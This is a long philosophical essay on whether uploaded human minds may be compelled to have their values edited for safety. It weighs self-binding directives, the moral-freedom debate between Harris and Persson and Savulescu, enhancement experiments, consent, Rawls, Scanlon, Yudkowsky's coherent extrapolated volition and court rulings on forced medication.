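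An upload can use an advance directive to specify when others should restore her. Psychiatry already has a similar tool, the self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which a patient agrees in advance to compulsory treatment in a later crisis. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

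In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82 per cent endorsed self-binding directives, and 89 per cent of the endorsers mentioned distorted thinking during illness. Of the 12 per cent who rejected the directives, two-fifths said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Only about 6 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so the figures may not be typical.

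These patients expected to recover and to agree with their earlier selves again. An upload who has edited her values may never do so, and she may still be thinking clearly. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts are usually meant to hold even when the later patient is most likely competent. Holding a competent upload to one would be hard paternalism by her earlier self. A directive should therefore apply without question only if she can no longer understand her situation. If she can, others should tell her what she once wanted and let her decide. The directive should also lapse unless she renews it, because otherwise she may end up like John.

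A timed reversal undoes an edit after, say, a month. It works even if the edit leaves the upload unable to ask for help, as long as the edit can't reach the timer. It is also much less drastic than restoring a backup, which would erase everything she had learned since. Suber notes that the reversal wouldn't undo any harm she did to others during the month, so he suggests experimenting only when one has no important work to do or can't hurt anyone.

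Someone still has to decide whether an upload may cancel the planned reversal of an edit to her mind. An edit that made her reckless might also make her cancel, but forbidding cancellation would override her even when she is competent and content. A reasonable compromise would be to reverse the edit unless she confirms it after talking to an examiner, who should check that she understands what she has lost but not judge whether she chose well.

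Suber thinks it would be paternalistic to impose any of these safeguards on someone who hasn't agreed to them. That is true, but a short delay or an interview is a small imposition when a mistake could be fatal. Forcing an upload to keep a backup is harder to justify if she has thought about the change and wants it to be permanent.

### Whether altruism is good for the altruist

A paternalist might argue for a Friendliness mandate because selfish people are lonely and kind people are happy. This may often be true, and it is a good reason to warn an upload before she deletes her sympathy, and perhaps to make her wait. A mandate would go further and overrule her even after she had heard the warning.

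A mandate that installed altruism would also interfere with the upload in an especially intrusive way, by changing which ends she can see as worth choosing. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* sets out and criticises Michael Cholbi's view that this kind of paternalism is the hardest to justify. On his view, changing how she ranks those ends is less bad, and merely stopping her from pursuing one is less bad still. The paper's counterexample is a recovered alcoholic who keeps her adult child from ever seeing drink as worth choosing. This doesn't seem very wrong if it saves the child's future self from liver failure and depression. But an upload who stops caring about strangers isn't obviously heading for comparable harm.

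If the aim is her happiness, making her altruistic is also an indirect way to achieve it. An authority that can install benevolence can probably make her more cheerful directly, without making her feel the suffering of everyone she hears about. The paternalist could reply that a good life needs more than pleasure, and that caring about others is part of it. Many philosophers would agree, but they would usually include friendship, knowledge and achievement too, and few people want the government to install those.

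The argument is weakest for the full-altruism requirement, which could take away nearly everything an upload has. Even if she were glad to give it up after the edit, that would do little to justify the requirement, since engineers could make her just as glad to spend her life counting blades of grass. Concern for future selves could even count against the requirement. If we may stop people from imposing great burdens on their later selves, we might have to stop an upload from making herself fully altruistic. *Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?* (2023), another reply to Wilkinson, raises this possibility in its title.

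## Whether required altruism destroys moral freedom

Some philosophers would object to a Friendliness mandate even if it worked perfectly and every upload were content, safe and ready to give her last spare processor to a stranger. People who can't help being kind may deserve no credit for it, and may have lost a freedom that matters more than good behaviour.

### The freedom to fall

The objection is usually called the "freedom to fall". Harris (2010), Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critic, took the name in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Knowing what is good doesn't guarantee doing it, and Harris thinks the gap between the two is entirely a matter of freedom. If a technology closed that gap, doing good would no longer be a choice, and Harris writes that "there is no virtue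 in doing what you must". He supports moral improvement through upbringing, education, wide reading and anything else that helps people reason better, all of which leave a person able to ignore what she has learned.

The argument assumes the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person acts freely, or is responsible for an act, only if she could have done otherwise. Philosophers disagree about what "could" means here. Compatibilists, who think that freedom can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do, often take it to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had decided to. Incompatibilists say that she could have done otherwise only if nothing before her decision settled what it would be. Harris seems to want to hold both views. Persson and Savulescu (2016) point out in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that he has said some version of compatibilism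 is probably right, but he also argues that moral obligation is incompatible with determinism. He concedes in an endnote to *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014) that this begs the question.

The ambiguity matters for uploads because an upload may run as a deterministic program. If so, none of her decisions was ever open in the incompatibilist's sense, and a mandate can't take that openness from her. Engineers could add a random number generator, but it is hard to see how that would make her kindness more admirable. Harris's objection should therefore rest on the compatibilist reading. On the simplest version of that reading, though, editing her motives doesn't take away her freedom either, because she could still rob her neighbour if she decided to, even though she never will decide to.

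Someone who cannot form a decision is hardly free to act on it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, argues that Harris conflates freedom of action with freedom of choice. The man in *A Clockwork Orange* can still choose violence, but his nausea stops him from acting on that choice, so on Pugh's reading the treatment removes his freedom of action. A different treatment might remove his freedom of choice by changing his feelings so that he never chose violence. Editing an upload's values threatens her freedom of choice, while a Sysop restricts only what she can do.

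### Jones, Black and a mechanism that stays idle

Frankfurt attacked the principle of alternate possibilities in 1969 with an example about a shooting. Diéguez and Véliz retell it in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has arranged to secretly manipulate Jones into shooting if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he still seems fully to blame.

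Persson and Savulescu make the same argument about praise. They imagine a "freaky mechanism" in a person's brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. If she decides rightly by herself, the mechanism stays idle. Her reasons are then the same as those of someone without the mechanism, so it is hard to see why she would deserve less praise.

Critics such as David Widerker and Robert Kane have asked how Black can know in time what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then something had determined it, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones was free. If no sign guarantees it, Jones might decide the other way before Black can react. A guard watching an upload could get the guarantee by running a copy of her a moment ahead with the same inputs. On deterministic hardware, the copy would make the same decision she is about to make.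 This makes Frankfurt's example technically possible, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks determined choices are never free.

Others reply that Jones did have an alternative, because it was up to him whether he or Black initiated the shooting. This seems right, but it is a slight basis for moral freedom, and it would also preserve the freedom of a person with the freaky mechanism.

Harris's own answer, as Pugh reconstructs it, is that people are responsible only if their decisions affect what happens. Jones's decision does not meet this condition if Smith will die either way. Pugh adds that on an Aristotelian view, a good life consists in acting virtuously, not just in being disposed to. This would explain why Harris thinks so much is at stake, and why he says the issue is liberty rather than praise. But victims need good lives too, and someone murdered by a free agent can no longer act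 virtuously.

I don't think a defender of mandates can get much from Frankfurt's case, even if it succeeds.

In Frankfurt's case, Black never intervenes, but a mandate to edit uploads' motives changes every upload it covers, and the edit is then among the actual causes of whatever the upload does. The case is therefore a better defence of a safeguard that intervenes only when an upload is about to make a forbidden choice than of an edit made in advance. Defending the edit requires showing that a person can be responsible for acting on motives that someone else gave her.

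### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) extends the idle mechanism to a whole society. The God Machine is a powerful computer that monitors all the mental states of every human being and can modify them within nanoseconds. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided on it, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the plan. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft because its inventors consider interference bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

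People in this society don't notice when the God Machine intervenes, but they know that it exists and what it is for, as Young (2020) stresses in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*. This makes them unlike Jones, who has never heard of Black. If someone refrains from murder but knows that he couldn't have committed one, he and his neighbours may wonder how much credit he deserves. The thought experiment also includes "Freedom Lovers", who take a course of moral enhancement so that the machine will never need to intervene. Young doubts that this would make them completely free, since they still couldn't commit the wrong acts.

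Harris calls the machine horrific and compares living under it to selling oneself into slavery. He also says nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from tax evasion. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if that knowledge requires the torture of a child. They admit that the machine goes further than the law, because people can break a law and take the punishment, but the machine makes them unable to commit the crime. They think the horror of the crimes justifies this.

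In the earlier example of a million uploads, a machine that blocked only attempts at catastrophe would intervene about once a decade, while a mandate would alter a million minds to prevent the same attempt. The machine is therefore much less intrusive in terms of the number of minds altered.

The machine still has power over everyone. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow applies Pettit's idea of domination and concludes that the machine's subjects are unfree even if it never intervenes, since the same technique could control any of their motives. Persson and Savulescu later make this worse by suggesting that an elected assembly could review what the machine prevents, but that the machine should stop members who were about to take murder off the list. It would then be changing how legislators vote, a much wider power than stopping murderers.

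### The 2016 exchange

In 2016 the journal *Neuroethics* published an exchange that began with Persson and Savulescu's response to Harris's book *How to Be Good*. They said that neither the freaky mechanism nor the God Machine counts as moral enhancement, because neither improves anyone's motives. They define moral enhancement as strengthening a person's capacity to feel sympathy in response to reasons for it, such as somebody's suffering. A drug that clouded the person's awareness of the suffering could not do that. They also think that women are on average more sympathetic than men, but nobody concludes that women are less free.

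Diéguez and Véliz give a historical example. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen greatly over the centuries because of better education, institutions and living standards. They argue that it would be absurd to say Europeans have become less free because fewer of them now seriously consider murder. They add that a more sensitive person may notice new ways to help, which would make up for some of the options she no longer considers.

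In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) accused Persson and Savulescu of saying "two mutually contradictory things". By his account, they now wanted only to motivate people to choose well, but still defended a machine that would stop people from choosing badly. He noted that in 2008 they had wanted enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, and had said it should be compulsory.

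*Enharrisment* (2016) replies that moral enhancement need not undermine freedom. The God Machine does undermine it, so it isn't moral enhancement, but the paper argues that it might still be justified because freedom has to be weighed against other values such as well-being.

They are right that one can, without contradiction, recommend better motives and also think that a machine that blocks murder would be worth its drawbacks. But Harris had found a real difficulty for the safety argument. Ordinary kindness leaves people free because it doesn't guarantee good behavior, and kind people do sometimes kill. The argument from catastrophic harm requires something close to a guarantee. A mandate that only makes uploads about as sympathetic as the kinder half of humanity avoids Harris's objection, but it doesn't make a million of them safe. The closer an edit comes to making catastrophe impossible,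 the harder it is to describe it as mere encouragement.

### Passports, painkillers and a locked room

Harris also disagreed with Persson and Savulescu about a man in a locked room, an example that goes back to John Locke. The man doesn't know that the door is locked, and he stays because he likes the company. Persson and Savulescu say that he stays freely, while Harris says that he isn't free to leave.

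Both statements can be true, since one is about what the man does and the other about his options. Harris gave further cases to show that options matter even if we never use them. An official secretly cancels your passport, but you never try to travel. A seriously ill man keeps enough painkillers to end his life, and someone replaces them with sugar pills, but he dies naturally without finding out. The God Machine deletes Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. In each case the victim seems to have lost something.

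These cases show that an upload could have a complaint about an edit even if she would never have acted on the motive it removed, but they don't show that her kindness is worthless, as the original objection claimed. They also involve options that a person has a right to keep. The ill man's pills threatened nobody else. Taking away someone's ability to torture is more like taking away a passport he had stolen. A full-altruism requirement would also remove an upload's ability to keep her whole income, which is more like the pills.

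### Teaching, painting and editing

Parents and teachers already change children's motives, so a defender of mandates can ask what is wrong with doing it faster. Sparrow answers that education takes place mostly in language. A teacher who tells a pupil not to bully must be ready to explain why, and the pupil may disagree and even change the teacher's mind. Someone who edits a person treats her as an object, and the only test of an edit is whether it works. On Sparrow's view, this difference affects her freedom even if the lesson and the edit leave her brain in the same state.

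Sparrow also asks whose morality the enhancers would use. People disagree about how much altruism a good person needs compared with a sense of justice, so anyone running a programme would have to take sides. They would impose the majority's view on everyone else, or a minority's view if the purpose was to correct the failings of ordinary people. More compassion isn't always an improvement either. Ecstasy makes people compassionate, but Sparrow expects that it would often make them behave worse when morality requires them to follow an abstract principle or help somebody far away. Requiring only minimum values would mean taking sides on fewer questions than requiring full altruism, since most people agree that murder is wrong even if they disagree about how generous to be.

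Pugh thinks critics have relied too much on the contrast with education. He uses Neil Levy's parity principle, under which we should judge an intervention in the brain by its benefits and drawbacks, as we would any other influence, rather than by its type. Many ordinary influences don't involve reasoning. For example, after studies suggested that a particular shade of pink reduces aggression, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells that colour, and violent confrontations declined. Prison itself removes freedom of action, and in preventive detention the state may hold people solely because of what they might do.

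Pugh uses this to pose a dilemma for anyone who objects to enhancement on grounds of freedom. If the freedom has only modest value, preventing serious harm outweighs it. If nothing outweighs it, then pink cells are also an outrage, which is hard to believe.

An upload's defenders can respond by treating the loss of freedom as a matter of degree. A prisoner can see the paint in his cell, find out what it is for, and escape its influence when he leaves. An edit can be permanent and invisible, and can change the judgement the upload would use to evaluate it. So the loss of freedom can be small enough for paint to be acceptable but large enough for a deep edit to need a very good reason. But this response gives up Harris's claim that the loss of freedom takes precedence, and it means that a small edit with large benefits may be permissible.

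### Taking motives away instead of adding them

In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2013), Thomas Douglas proposes improving people by weakening what he calls counter-moral emotions, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse towards violent aggression, rather than by installing good motives. He concedes that giving someone a new brute desire might reduce her freedom. Removing a bias or a temptation need not, because it was interfering with her judgement. One of his examples is a judge who knows that a racial bias affects his decisions.

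Harris doubted that such emotions can be separated as easily as this suggests. Racial prejudice usually includes false beliefs, which education can correct. Strong aversions are also part of a decent character, and someone who felt none towards her family's torturer would lack part of that character. He said he would welcome a treatment precise enough to remove only the bad aversions, but doubted that one would ever exist.

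Early uploads could not edit themselves that precisely, though later ones might. Even then, Douglas's argument works best when an emotion interferes with what the person herself thinks is right, as when a judge wants to be fair but his bias stops him. An upload who still endorses her selfishness after reflection has no such conflict. Removing her selfishness would not free her judgement from anything, so a mandate to remove it would have to count as adding a motive, even if the engineers only deleted code.

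Douglas also describes a man who thinks he should care more about the global poor and sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice. Harris accepted this because the man has chosen the method for reasons he still has. Pugh makes two replies, both of which depend on who made the choice: a man could choose a drug for the same reasons, and the reasoning would disappear if a stranger secretly reprogrammed the television.

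### Voluntary enhancement

The bioethicist Vojin Rakić concludes that moral enhancement should be voluntary. He agrees with Persson and Savulescu that people need it, but he thinks those who would make it compulsory give survival too much weight. He also thinks that a person who freely chooses enhancement loses no freedom.

Freely choosing a change does not always preserve freedom, since a person can freely choose to become a slave. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* objects that even with consent, a treatment aimed at attitudes bypasses the person's reasoning and makes her a passive recipient, unlike someone who works at changing herself in therapy. That may be true of a patient who swallows a pill, but it is less true of an upload who studies an edit, argues about it with friends and can still reverse it.

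Rakić's proposal relies on volunteers, but the people who most need enhancement are the least likely to volunteer. Harris says he would not want to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he might lack the courage when the time came. He is entitled to make that choice for himself, but the other people a catastrophe would kill might choose differently.

### What experiments have shown

The evidence that technology can make people more altruistic is thin, though most of this debate assumes it can. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005), Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave 58 male students a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. Each student then decided how much money to send to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger could return any amount. Thirteen of the 29 students on oxytocin sent everything,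 compared with six of the 29 on placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a preregistered replication with 677 participants and found no overall effect on trust. There was some sign of an effect in people who were already distrustful, but only in an exploratory analysis.

Even the original result concerned trust, which isn't the same as altruism, since a student who sends a stranger everything may do so because they expect to get more back.

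Serotonin looks more promising, though its benefit is unclear. *Normal Human Variation* discusses a study of citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises serotonin levels. People who took it were less likely to endorse harming one person to save several, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one ought to push him. For a very powerful upload it probably would be, since a minimum-values requirement is meant to ensure reluctance to harm people for the greater good. Under a strict full-altruism requirement, that reluctance might be a defect.

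In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues had 175 healthy adults, about half of them in the citalopram part of the study, trade real money against mildly painful electric shocks. On placebo, people gave up about 44p to spare a stranger a shock and 35p to spare themselves one. On a single dose of citalopram, they gave up about 73p and 60p. They valued sparing the stranger roughly a quarter more than sparing themselves on placebo, and a fifth more on citalopram. The drug made people more averse to causing pain, but it didn't make them care more about strangers relative to themselves.

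Electrical stimulation can also shift attitudes. Diéguez and Véliz describe an experiment in which a weak current through the medial prefrontal cortex reduced 60 Dutch students' implicit bias against people with Moroccan names. The researchers thought the current had strengthened cognitive control. If so, it gave the students more control over their reactions while bypassing their reasoning, which counts against Harris's assumption that bypassing reason always reduces freedom. But this was one small study, and the effect was temporary. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* likewise predicts that stimulation will change people's tendencies in some moral decisions rather than improve them generally.

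These experiments show little about editing an upload. Citalopram and oxytocin act on many parts of the brain at once and wear off, while an edit could permanently change particular connections, so the failure to replicate the oxytocin result doesn't show that an edit would fail. Nor can the experiments show that an edit would leave an upload free. Students on citalopram could still give shocks, and many did, because the drug's effect was modest. An edit strong enough to satisfy the safety argument would have to work on nearly everyone, in situations far more tempting than a laboratory game, and keep working after the upload had edited other parts of herself.

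### Which mandates the objection defeats

The freedom objection defeats a mandate meant to make uploads virtuous. If an authority installs benevolence in someone who rejects it, her later good deeds initially reflect the authority's choice more than hers. She might make the motive her own by reflecting on it and choosing to keep it, but only if she could also remove it, which the mandate is designed to prevent. Defenders of the safety argument can accept this because they care about other people's survival rather than whether the upload deserves moral credit.

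The objection from moral freedom also defeats a requirement that existing uploads be made fully altruistic, though for a different reason. Such an edit would take away an upload's choice between many lives that violate nobody's rights. Safety requires only that she leave other people alone, so she would lose a great deal of freedom without a matching gain in safety.

A minimum-values requirement is still defensible, although an upload loses some moral freedom under it. An upload who can't bring herself to attack anyone can still be generous or mean, and her neighbours have a strong claim not to be murdered. She loses more freedom if an authority edits her against her will than if she accepts the edit in exchange for dangerous powers she could have done without. She also loses more if the edit makes her forget what she had decided, as the God Machine does, than if it gives her a reluctance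 she can understand and reason about.

A rule that only forbids her from deleting her ordinary sympathy hardly affects the freedom to fall, since people with ordinary sympathy often do wrong. Such a rule does restrict her right to modify her own mind, which is a serious objection but a different one from Harris's.

New minds are much like people born with a gentle temperament. We praise such people for their kindness without asking whether they chose their temperament, and we could praise a digital person whose makers gave her a gentle one. Harris's objection would apply to her if her makers had also made her unable ever to question it.

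## Who may impose values, and on what conditions

Even if engineers could give an upload a gentler temperament without making her less free, someone would have to decide that she must have it, and she could ask what gives them the right. People often expect the answer to depend on whether morality is objective.

### Whether an objective morality would settle it

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose they are right, and one of the truths is that everybody ought to count strangers' interests equally with her own. A selfish upload would then be acting wrongly, but it wouldn't follow that anyone may make her stop. People ought to keep their promises to friends, and hardly anyone thinks the police should see to it. Whether others may enforce a duty is a further moral question, and the true morality might forbid rewriting the people who break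 it. (Bostrom's argument to believers in objective morality doesn't help here, since it concerns what a mind may discover for itself.)

A mandate would get more support from a kind of realism that, like Kant's, treats immorality as a form of irrationality. The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw (2016), in *The Right to Bodily Integrity and the Rehabilitation of Offenders*, notes that doctors who treat a psychotic patient by force are trying to restore her rationality. The same reason would cover sane offenders only if Kant was right, in which case making a selfish upload benevolent would be like curing a delusion. Shaw calls Kant's view controversial and points out that many crimes get the criminal exactly what he wants. Even if the view is correct, irrationality alone may not justify force, since we let people smoke and gamble irrationally.

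Even if there are no moral truths, it doesn't follow that nobody may impose values on anybody. People who deny moral truths sometimes draw this conclusion, but it is itself a moral claim. A rule also doesn't need a moral truth behind it to be fair. British drivers keep left only because people settled on it, and it is still fair to fine someone who drives on the right there.

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single correct theory of morality to discover, and expected that people would have to decide on the answer. Moral realists and their opponents therefore both have to say whose decision counts.

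### Agreeing to an edit when the alternative is death

The simplest source of authority is the upload's own agreement. If she accepts an edit as a term of uploading, she can hardly complain that the company kept to the contract. But a dying patient who refuses the terms will die, so it is doubtful that she chooses freely.

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice in jurisdictions that offer sex offenders early release if they take drugs that lower their testosterone. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, quotes Kari Vanderzyl, who called the practice "inherently coercive", and William Green, who thought that a man facing a long sentence or even death cannot choose freely. The usual reply is that pressure doesn't make consent invalid. A patient with a gangrenous leg agrees to an amputation because she will otherwise die, and nobody thinks the surgeon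 has coerced her.

A gunman differs from the surgeon because he threatens to take something his victim already has a right to. The comparison therefore depends on whether the dying patient has a right to be uploaded without the edit. If a private company has only just invented the procedure, perhaps she doesn't. But if hospitals upload everyone who is dying, turning her away for refusing the edit is like withholding insulin from a diabetic until she promises half her income to charity. The diabetic would probably promise, but we would still blame the hospital for demanding it.

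A hospital may require a patient with tuberculosis to wear a mask, because treating her on the ward endangers other people. By the same reasoning, a company could require an edit that gives a patient a stable respect for other people's rights if uploading would make her dangerous. But the company could avoid the danger by running her unedited at human speed on one machine, with no power to copy herself, and require the edit only if she wants more than that. She would then be choosing between an ordinary life and a powerful one, and her consent would be about as free as a pilot's consent to medical checks. This reasoning doesn't justify requiring full altruism, because she doesn't endanger anybody by keeping her money to herself.

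Even freely given consent binds only the people who give it, so it can't justify a mandate that also covers uploads who never agreed. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent reliably protects even minds as capable as a human adult. Makers can design minds to consent, and an unusually compliant person can copy herself until her copies form an enormous exploited underclass. The copies would all remember agreeing, as the copies of Hanson's contract lawyer would.

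### What she would have agreed to

An authority that lacks people's actual consent can claim that they would consent if they understood. We accept this claim from a surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition", as opposed to his decision to ask for box A.

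He also warned people not to rely on it much when they deal with one another. We are bad at guessing what others would want, and evolution has made us too ready to run their lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. An upload who has read the safety argument and still refuses to be edited is in the same position. If an official insists that a wiser version of her would accept, but counts benevolence as part of wisdom, his claim is true by definition and gives us no information about her.

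Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned what it was worth, a court can't make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. At most, the fact that people would have agreed to a rule is evidence that the rule is fair.

Benefiting people is not enough either. In April 2002 Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that takes 99 per cent of the universe and helps humans on request in the remaining 1 per cent. He thought this fell short of Friendliness, and that uploading people without their consent did too.

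### Justifying a rule to people who disagree

John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon tried to explain what makes a rule fair among people who will never share one view of the good life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In the case of uploaded minds, they would not know whether they were biological or uploaded, weak or powerful, generous or selfish. They would want protection from very powerful minds and from having their own minds rewritten.

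Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment doesn't work for uploads. He thought people choosing principles of justice would reject any that were too demanding for people to bear. Engineers might remove that strain by editing whoever felt it, so it is no longer a reason to reject full altruism. His defence of liberty of conscience still applies, because a chooser who might turn out to have deep convictions won't risk accepting an authority that can delete them.

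In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about how to live, and that only oppression could keep a whole society loyal to one comprehensive doctrine. He concluded that the state may use its power over basic matters only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. A ban on killing meets this standard, because a monk, a libertarian and a utilitarian can each accept it for their own reasons. A full-altruism requirement is itself a comprehensive doctrine, and the monk and the libertarian may both reject it. A minimum-values requirement is harder to classify, because everyone might agree that nobody should attack others but still disagree about whether the authority may instill that conviction in them.

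In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits it. He compares individual objections instead of adding them up. In the earlier example of a million uploads, each biological person could object to a principle that lets anyone hold catastrophic power without safeguards, because it gives him a 9.5 per cent chance of dying every year. An upload could object to a minimum-values requirement because it forbids her to become someone who would attack him. His objection seems stronger, unless a limit on her hardware would protect him just as well, in which case she can reasonably reject the requirement.

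A requirement of full altruism does worse on this test. A starving stranger has a strong objection to a rule that lets the upload ignore him, and Scanlon accepted that people must help when doing so takes only a modest sacrifice. But the upload can meet that objection by paying tax. The stranger has no comparable objection to her caring more about herself than about him.

Rawls's and Scanlon's theories both rely heavily on the word "reasonable". Someone who is certain that only benevolent minds are safe can dismiss every refusal as unreasonable, and neither theory has a formula that rules this out.

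### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed calculating what people would want instead of arguing about it. In this scheme, coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligent AI would model humanity and work out what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act where those wishes agree. He meant this only as a starting procedure, which the extrapolated wishes could replace.

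Part of the calculation follows people's wishes about themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count the murder as something he wants. This depends on Fred's wish to be better. If an upload has deleted her sympathy and likes the result, the AI has less reason to discount her wish to harm someone.

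When people's wishes conflict, the AI weighs how strongly people hold each wish, how far it contradicts their other wishes ("muddle"), how unpredictable it is ("spread"), and how hard it would be to explain to them as they are now ("distance"). A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore block a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Some conflicts should shrink as people learn more, since people often disagree because they have guessed differently about the facts. Yudkowsky also expected hatreds to cancel out and goodwill to add up, as in his earlier scheme of superimposing everyone's motives. If the wishes still conflict, the AI must not force them to agree, and it may have to report that humanity wants nothing in particular.

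Under a rule Yudkowsky proposed, preventing something would take less agreement than steering everyone towards a specific future. A minimum-values requirement should then be easier to approve than full altruism, because it excludes only attacks rather than directing everybody into one way of life. But the rule is weak support, since Yudkowsky demoted it before he finished the paper because he had come to worry that it would make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to correct.

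The most serious objection is that nobody's rights are safe. Christian Rovner, who described himself as a libertarian, worried that the scheme could coerce people. Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80 per cent of humanity might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, or make sure they grew up selfish too. He refused to write in a bill of rights because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, though he guessed that the system's successor would include one. The main safeguard he suggested was a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. He also argued that a collective procedure can later hand everything over to individuals, but an individual procedure can never go back. That argument supports caution about the design, but it doesn't protect anyone the majority coerces in the meantime.

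Somebody also has to choose whose wishes go into the calculation. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would start with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees. If every copy of an upload counted as a person, one upload who doubled her number of copies daily would outnumber eight billion people after 33 days. If copies didn't count, the programmers would have excluded persons before the procedure began.

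The scheme also can't supply the moral authority that a defender of mandates would need. Yudkowsky wrote that its output "has no moral authority", and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He wanted it to give humanity emergency help without arguing or demanding allegiance. An upload who refuses benevolence can likewise object that a prediction of what humanity would want for her isn't her consent.

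The paper is more useful as a test for people who write rules for everyone. Yudkowsky asked how he would advise al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence if they sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and he decided to follow that advice himself. He couldn't tell them to install his own morality, because they would never agree. People drafting a Friendliness mandate could likewise ask what limits they would want on drafters whose idea of benevolence they detest. They would probably want those drafters to forbid attacks and leave everything else alone.

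### Forced medication

States already change some people's minds by force, and courts have worked out when they may. Charles Sell, a former dentist with a history of delusions, faced charges of fraud and attempted murder. A judge found him unfit to stand trial, and he refused antipsychotic drugs. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003), six of the nine justices held that the government may medicate a defendant against his will to make him fit for trial, but only on four conditions:

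1. Important government interests are at stake, such as trying a serious crime, and the facts of the case don't weaken them too much.
2. The drugs are substantially likely to make him fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would make the trial unfair.
3. Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve much the same result. The court must also consider gentler ways to get him to take the drugs, such as an order backed by penalties for contempt.
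4. The drugs are in his best medical interest.

The justices expected that few cases would qualify, and they set aside the order to medicate Sell. The experts had testified mainly about whether he was dangerous, so nobody had properly examined how the drugs would affect his trial. The justices also let him appeal before the trial because an acquittal could not undo forced medication, though the three dissenters thought he should have waited.

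Later courts have enforced these conditions. *Government Interest in Sell Proceedings* describes Mr. Boima's case, in which an appeals court found that the lower court had ordered medication without discussing the first condition.

Danger to others is a separate ground for forced medication, and it is closer to the safety argument. In *Sell*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to consider this ground first because experts can assess it more objectively. Under *Washington v. Harper* (1990), a prison may medicate an inmate by force if he has a serious mental illness, he is dangerous to himself or others, and the treatment is in his medical interest. But the Court also asked in *Sell* why it would ever be appropriate to force these drugs on someone who is competent and not dangerous, and most uploads under a universal mandate would be both.

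### Douglas on offenders

Douglas argues that we may be too quick to demand consent. He imagines a prison that restricts movement and company but is otherwise safe and decent. Most people think a serious crime makes an offender liable to years in such a place, whether he agrees or not. Douglas asks why the crime never makes him liable to an injection that would help to rehabilitate him.

Douglas doubts that the right to bodily integrity is stronger than the right to move about freely. An injection with mild side effects may do less harm than years of confinement, and both override what the offender wants. He also imagines two women with a new strain of Ebola. Only three months' quarantine would stop Jill from infecting others, and only an injection would stop Jane. Both refuse. Douglas thinks justifying the quarantine should require at least as great a threat as justifying the injection.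 He doesn't claim to have refuted the demand for consent, and he isn't defending major surgery.

Shaw replies that an epidemic is an emergency, and so a poor guide to running a justice system day to day. Douglas's cases also offer only two options, while a state dealing with an offender has at least three. Her own example is Joe, who lives in a remote cottage and sometimes loses consciousness at the wheel. The authorities could let him drive, stop him from driving, or forcibly inject him with a drug that keeps him conscious. She thinks they should stop him from driving, even though he depends on the car to see his friends.

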